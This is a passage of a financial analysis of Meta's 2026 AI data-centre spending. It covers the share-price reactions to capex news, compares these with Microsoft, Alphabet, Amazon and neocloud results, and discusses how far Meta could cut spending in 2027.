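Share prices also have less influence over Meta than over most companies, because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Executives' pay discourages a slowdown too. Gerut reports that Meta granted Susan Li and other executives stock options that target a market value of $9.46 trillion, more than five times what the company was worth in October. Saving a few tens of billions of dollars on data centers wouldn't get them close to that, so the options encourage a big bet on AI. But Meta plans to sell new shares to fund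 construction, and a low share price would make that more expensive.

### Meta's share price in 2026

Six moves in Meta's shares followed news about its spending or its plan to sell computing power.

| Date | News | Change in Meta's shares | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Capex forecast raised by $10 billion at both ends | Down over 6% | After hours |
| 1 July | Bloomberg reports the plan to rent out computing power | Up almost 9% | Over the day |
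| Week to 10 July | Zuckerberg says selling computing power "makes sense" | Up about 15% | Over the week |
| 29 July | Profit and free cash flow fall, low end of capex forecast rises | Down 6% to 7%, and 10% at worst | After hours |
| 21 October | Revenue beats forecasts, free cash flow turns negative, low end of capex forecast rises | Up over 5% | After hours |
| 22 October | First full trading day after those results | Down 7% | At the close |

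After-hours trading takes place once the stock exchange has closed. It involves relatively few trades, often made before investors have read the company's filings, so a price from that evening may not last. For example, Meta's shares were up more than 5% on the evening it announced its October results, but Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 694 Points as Meta Stock Slumps After Earnings* reported that they closed the next day down 7%, their worst day since July.

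Meta's evening share-price falls in April and July could also have reversed. But if 22 October was the shares' worst day since July, they must have had a day about as bad or worse in July. That was most likely the day after the July results, so the July fall probably lasted.

One reason for the October reversal was a regulatory filing. According to FinancialContent's *Why Meta (META) shares are getting obliterated today* (2026), the filing showed about $825 billion of future spending commitments, up from nearly $700 billion in July. The total includes $356 billion for leases that haven't started and $455 billion for contracts that Meta can't cancel. Meta had added roughly $125 billion in about three months, more than three times its capex for the quarter. Investors had welcomed the revenue growth on Wednesday evening, but by Thursday morning they also had to consider these larger commitments.

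Meta's fall on 22 October also came on a bad day for technology shares. The Nasdaq Composite index lost 2.6%, although most American shares rose, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). The article said that AI shares had been swinging on fears that high interest rates might threaten the boom. The Nasdaq's drop accounts for only part of Meta's fall, which was a little over four percentage points larger.

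Suppliers' shares fell too, even though Meta had just raised its minimum spending. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, lost nearly 6% and CoreWeave more than 10%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026). GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, fell 10.6% as Meta's plans raised worries about financing. If investors had believed Meta could keep spending at this rate, a larger budget should have been good news for its suppliers. Lam Research, which makes chip-making equipment, added to investors' worries by warning that supply problems would delay its shipments.

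### Why the shares rose in July

The rise on 1 July followed news of possible revenue, not of a spending cut. Chip shares fell that day, as did CoreWeave and Nebius. Either an oversupply of computing power or coming competition from Meta could explain the falls in CoreWeave and Nebius, so their share prices don't show which was the cause.

Investors reacted very strongly to the little they knew. Meta was worth roughly $1.45 trillion before the report, so a 9% rise added about $130 billion. In the earlier rental example, an idle one-gigawatt site was worth $37.9 billion if Meta could rent it out for five years at the rate OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle. Meta would need more than three such sites to justify the rise, but SemiAnalysis's example of what it might rent out was 200 megawatts.

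Investors may have expected a far larger rental business than anyone had described. They may also have been relieved that Meta was thinking about its return on the data centers at all. If relief explains much of the rise, part of ZeroHedge's argument is stronger, because that relief suggests investors would have welcomed other signs of discipline, including lower spending.

By the following week, Wolfe Research had estimated that each gigawatt Meta rented out for about $25 billion a year could raise its earnings per share by around 20% (Dina, 2026, *Meta's best week since 2024, explained by one word*). But $25 billion is nearly twice the rent in OpenAI's contract with Oracle, and Meta had no customer.

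By 22 October, Meta's shares had fallen back to where they started the year, while the Nasdaq Composite was up 11.9%. The stock had moved more than 5% in a day 16 times over the previous year, about once every three weeks, so a single move of 6% or 7% is fairly ordinary for Meta.

None of the six moves followed a cut in spending. After the layoffs in May, Bank of America analyst Justin Post expected Meta to lower the top of its 2026 capex range by $1 billion or $2 billion, according to Axios' *Meta and Microsoft report ballooning AI expenses*. In July, Meta left the top unchanged and raised the bottom by $5 billion. The cut Post expected would have been only about 1% of the year's spending, so investors would have learned little from it.

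### Other companies' spending drew different reactions

Investors didn't punish every company that spent heavily. In April, when Meta fell, Alphabet and Amazon rose after hours because their cloud businesses were growing with AI. Melissa Otto, head of research at Visible Alpha, a company that collects analysts' forecasts, told Gerut that investors were getting frustrated with how much cash Meta was burning. In July, Microsoft gained 2.4% after hours although its quarterly capex had risen 70% to $41 billion. That same evening, *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed* (Roytburg, 2026) described cloud businesses as an "escape hatch" that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had and Meta lacked.

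Even before the July report, there were signs that a cloud business might not be enough to reassure investors. At midday on 22 June, Alphabet was down 6% and Amazon 4%, and *Alphabet Sinks 6%, Amazon Slides 4% Amid AI Capex Anxiety* (Moadel, 2026) linked the falls to worries about capex. By the end of October, investors were reacting much more harshly to the companies running short of cash than to Microsoft.

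| Company and date of results | What it reported | Share price afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 21 October | Free cash flow of −$2.1 billion | Down 7% at the next close |
| Microsoft, 28 October | Positive free cash flow, less capex than expected | Up about 2.5% after hours |
| Alphabet, 28 October | Free cash flow of −$9 billion | Lost over $500 billion of market value |
| Amazon, 29 October | Rapid cloud growth, weaker free cash flow | Fell, then recovered nearly 3% on 2 November |

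The Alphabet figures come from Moadel's *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%* (2026). *Amazon Stock Rebounds Nearly 3% After Post-Earnings Selloff* (International Business Times, 2026) reported Amazon's recovery. *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) described a widening financial gap between Microsoft and rivals that increasingly have to raise money from investors.

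Four companies are too few to prove a rule, and cash flow wasn't the only difference between them. Alphabet's advertising business also did worse than in the previous quarter, while Microsoft beat forecasts for both revenue and profit. But the pattern is plausible, because when a company pays for data centers from its own profits, shareholders can treat the spending as a gamble it can afford to lose. Once it needs to borrow or sell shares, they have to consider what happens if lenders and investors stop providing money.

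If this is what investors want, a company could please them by cutting capex, as ZeroHedge's source predicted, or by earning more from what it has already built. Meta did the latter in July. Its shares rose, and its suppliers lost no orders.

### Microsoft's smaller bill

Microsoft's results are the nearest thing to a test of whether investors reward lower spending. Its capex for July to September 2026 was $45.2 billion, about 11% below the $50.67 billion that 财联社 reported analysts had expected. Its shares rose that evening, and by midday on 30 October the chip-rental companies CoreWeave and Nebius were down 11% and 9%, according to Moadel. ZeroHedge's source had predicted both the gain and the losses.

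Microsoft hadn't chosen to spend less, though. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, blamed delays in capacity that other companies were supposed to deliver. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," she said. Microsoft expected capex of more than $50 billion in the following quarter.

Microsoft did lower its forecast for all of 2026, from $175 billion to about $170 billion. 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) reports that some of the late capacity had slipped into the second half of the year. Hood presumably meant the second half of Microsoft's fiscal year, January to June 2027. If so, the 2026 total fell because Microsoft will spend the $5 billion a few months late.

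Another obvious explanation for the rise in Microsoft's shares is that revenue at Azure, its cloud business, grew by 48%, up from 43% in the previous quarter and more than analysts expected. Investors might have bid up the shares just as much if Microsoft had spent the full $50.67 billion.

Spending did slow in one category. Capex on longer-lived assets fell by about a third over the year, from $17 billion to $11 billion, even though total capex grew by 30%. Spending on assets that wear out quickly, mainly chips, nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion. These short-lived assets made up about three-quarters of the $45.2 billion total. A year earlier, that share was half.

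That could be an early warning, since a company that puts up fewer buildings this year will have less room for chips in two years. But Microsoft counts leased data centers in its capex, and it said leases made up a smaller share than usual, so the late deliveries may account for much of the drop. Microsoft opened 24 new data centers in the same quarter, according to 第一财经's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026).

Microsoft's orders gave investors little reason to expect a slowdown. In its *FY27 Q1* results, Microsoft reported a commercial backlog of $677 billion, up 73% from a year earlier. According to Herrera, Anthropic alone has committed to paying Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for computing power between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses that capacity. That is about $7 billion a year. But new orders fell 12% from a quarter in which Microsoft had signed one unusually large contract.

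The neoclouds' share prices are a poor guide to demand. CoreWeave's shares fell by more than 10% on 22 October, after Meta raised its minimum spending, and by 11% on 30 October, after Microsoft spent less than expected. Investors seem to have been worried mainly about CoreWeave's debts. Its interest costs rose to $640 million in the second quarter from $267 million a year earlier. It has a $104 billion backlog but can collect the money only after it delivers the computing power, so a late data center hurts it even when demand is strong.

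### What happened when Meta cut spending in 2022 and 2023

Investors have previously rewarded Meta for spending less. In October 2022, with revenue falling and Reality Labs losing more than $13 billion a year, the company forecast a large increase in costs for 2023. It then cut its spending plans.

| Announcement | Capex forecast for 2023 ($ billion) | Other news | Shares the next day or same day |
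|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2022 | 34–39 | Revenue down 4%, higher costs forecast | Down 25% |
| 9 November 2022 | 34–37 | 11,000 layoffs | Up 5% |
| 1 February 2023 | 30–33 | $40 billion more for buybacks, lower costs forecast | Up 23% |

Meta lowered the midpoint of its 2023 capex forecast by $5 billion in just over three months. It spent $28.1 billion that year, 12% less than in 2022. By the end of 2023, its shares traded at about four times their November 2022 low.

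In February 2023 Meta cut the midpoint of its capex forecast by $4 billion, and its market value rose by more than $90 billion in a day. The cut can't explain that rise by itself, because avoiding $4 billion of spending should have added only $4 billion even if shareholders had expected all of it to be wasted. They were also responding to better-than-expected revenue, lower running costs and more buybacks. Above all, they could now believe that Zuckerberg would limit spending when the business was under pressure, which mattered for every later year.

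A cut in 2027 would come in different circumstances from those of 2022. Meta's revenue was shrinking then and its shares had lost more than three-quarters of their value, so investors had low expectations and were eager for restraint. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was growing by 26%. Shareholders who think AI is behind some of this growth might take a capex cut as a sign that the growth was about to end.

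Meta could also save much more now than it could in 2023. Capex was about 27% of its revenue in 2022 and 54% in the third quarter of 2026. Cutting capex by a tenth would save $14 billion a year, more than three times the reduction Meta announced in February 2023. But Meta has signed far more contracts than it had then, so it couldn't reduce its spending as quickly.

The other large companies didn't clearly follow Meta's example. Amazon reduced its capital spending in 2023, but mostly on warehouses and transport, after overbuilding during the pandemic. Alphabet's capex barely changed, and Microsoft's grew. A year later Meta was spending $39.2 billion, more than before the cut. The episode is good evidence that investors can reward a company for restraint, but almost no evidence that one company's cut will reduce the whole industry's spending.

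### What analysts expect for 2027

Forecasts for the whole industry are still rising. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together expected to spend over $700 billion on capex in 2026, according to Herrera. Meta and Microsoft account for about $310 billion of that, which leaves more than $390 billion for Amazon and Alphabet.

The table compares UBS's estimates, published by July, with Visible Alpha's October averages of many analysts' forecasts, in billions of dollars. The UBS figures for 2025, 2027 and 2028 were calculated from its 2026 estimate and the growth rates it gave.

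| Year | UBS | Visible Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 382 | 404 |
| 2026 | 673 | 790 |
| 2027 | 841 | 1,200 |
| 2028 | 892 | – |

UBS expected capex growth to fall from 76% in 2026 to 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028. Visible Alpha's figures imply growth of 96% in 2026 and 52% in 2027. The forecasts cover different companies, so the $359 billion gap between them for 2027 doesn't measure the change in expectations between July and October. But Visible Alpha's 2027 figure isn't an outlier, because in September Morgan Stanley also forecast $1.2 trillion of worldwide cloud capex for that year.

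Part of the growth in capex comes from rising prices. Zuckerberg, for example, blamed Meta's April increase partly on memory prices. If memory became cheaper in 2027, capex could total less than $1.2 trillion even if no company canceled any servers.

Capex growth will also have to slow within a few years, even if every data center makes money. Parekh puts the AI build-out at 3.6% of American GDP, compared with 2.2% for the railroads at their peak and 1.1% for the internet and telecoms boom. Another two years of 50% growth would take it to about 8%, or slightly less if the economy grew as well.

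### Slower growth could be enough to hurt suppliers

Chipmakers' shares can fall long before hyperscalers cut their budgets. Suppose chip sales double from $100 billion to $200 billion in a year, then rise to $250 billion and then to $265 billion. Sales never fall, but growth drops from 100% to 25% and then to 6%. An investor who paid a price based on 30% annual growth would lose money.

In July, some fund managers were preparing for slower spending growth. *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Masoni, 2026) reports that Alexis Bossard of Edmond de Rothschild Asset Management had sold chip shares and bought Amazon. He said an end to capex growth would be a relief for hyperscalers and a bad sign for chipmakers. Alberto Conca of the investment firm LFG+ZEST had also moved money from chipmakers into hyperscalers, because capex was using nearly all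 of the hyperscalers' cash and he expected them to become more disciplined.

These investors were betting on the reward that ZeroHedge's source described, before any company had slowed its spending. They were unusual. In a Bank of America survey that month, 82% of fund managers named chip shares as the most crowded trade, and none said they were betting against them. Such crowding makes a fall sharper, because almost everyone who might want to own the shares already does.

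On 22 October Meta fell 7% and chip shares nearly 6%, so an investor who had sold chip shares to buy Meta would have done slightly worse that day than one who had kept them. The swap pays off only if hyperscalers slow their spending. Until they do, bad news about their cash flow can hurt both their shares and their suppliers'.

Empirical Research, an investment research firm, noted in July that analysts were forecasting slower capex growth for hyperscalers but still expected very fast sales growth at their suppliers. To meet those sales forecasts, suppliers would need hyperscalers to spend more than analysts expected, or they would need to find other customers. The higher forecasts in October suggest that analysts mostly resolved the mismatch by raising their capex estimates, which leaves suppliers even more dependent on the hyperscalers' plans for 2027.

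### How much Meta could cut in 2027

Meta has given no sign that it will slow down first. According to FinancialContent, Li indicated on the October earnings call that heavy investment would continue into 2027 because Muse needs so much computing power. Meta also raised its forecast for total 2026 expenses to between $175 billion and $179 billion.

Of the $825 billion in commitments, $121.4 billion falls due in 2027. Meta has to pay this unless it can renegotiate, but some of it is for running costs such as electricity and cloud services, so the figure isn't a minimum for capex. Even if all of it were capex, Meta could spend $89 billion less than the $210 billion analysts expected without breaking a contract.

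Meta could therefore slow down sharply by not placing some of its 2027 orders. Its longer commitments constrain it more. The remaining $700 billion or so falls due either in the last months of 2026 or after 2027. After 2027, Meta will have to pay for leases and contracts it signed while computing power was scarce, whatever it thinks of AI by then.

Stephen Ju, an analyst at UBS, thinks Meta has less reason to cut back than its share price suggests. He told clients that three years of investment was beginning to produce better advertising and faster adoption of Meta's AI products, Kiplinger reports. If he is right, Meta could satisfy investors without cutting spending, by letting revenue catch up.

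### Companies that slowed because they had to

In October, Tesla cut its 2026 capex forecast from $25 billion to $20 billion, and its shares fell 3.1% the next day. There is no sign that investors rewarded the cut, but this is weak evidence of how they would respond to a slowdown in AI spending, because Tesla mainly makes cars, its operating costs had risen 39%, and technology shares fell almost as much that day.

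Data centers were also becoming harder to build and finance. In July, New York became the first American state to halt construction of large new data centers, for one year. Masoni reports that Empirical Research estimated about 70% of planned American projects faced some local opposition. According to Parekh, the Financial Times described project delays and shaky investor confidence across the industry in October. Parekh also noted that companies raised only $23 billion of AI-related debt worldwide in September, down from $113 billion in June. Lenders had become warier of neoclouds, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank.

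By early December, Bloomberg Intelligence had cut its estimate of neoclouds' capex for 2027–2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence blamed limited infrastructure, worse financing conditions and growing concern about data center expansion. It expected neoclouds' capex to grow by about 40% in 2027 and by less than 10% in 2028.

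The reduction averages $129 billion a year, or about 11% of the $1.2 trillion that analysts expect the industry to spend in 2027. Bloomberg Intelligence also lowered its capex estimates for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by 2%. Neither company had announced a cut of that size, and analysts change their estimates more often than companies change their plans. But this is the first sizable downgrade to hyperscaler capex estimates since ZeroHedge's post.

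This slowdown looks different from the one that ZeroHedge's source imagined, because investors aren't rewarding it. CoreWeave's shares were down 24% for the year by the end of October. A neocloud that can't borrow has to give up orders whether or not its shareholders approve, and its customers still need the computing power. Some will build it themselves, which moves the spending to the hyperscalers. Chipmakers' sales might barely change, unless the hyperscalers' own investors also object to the spending.
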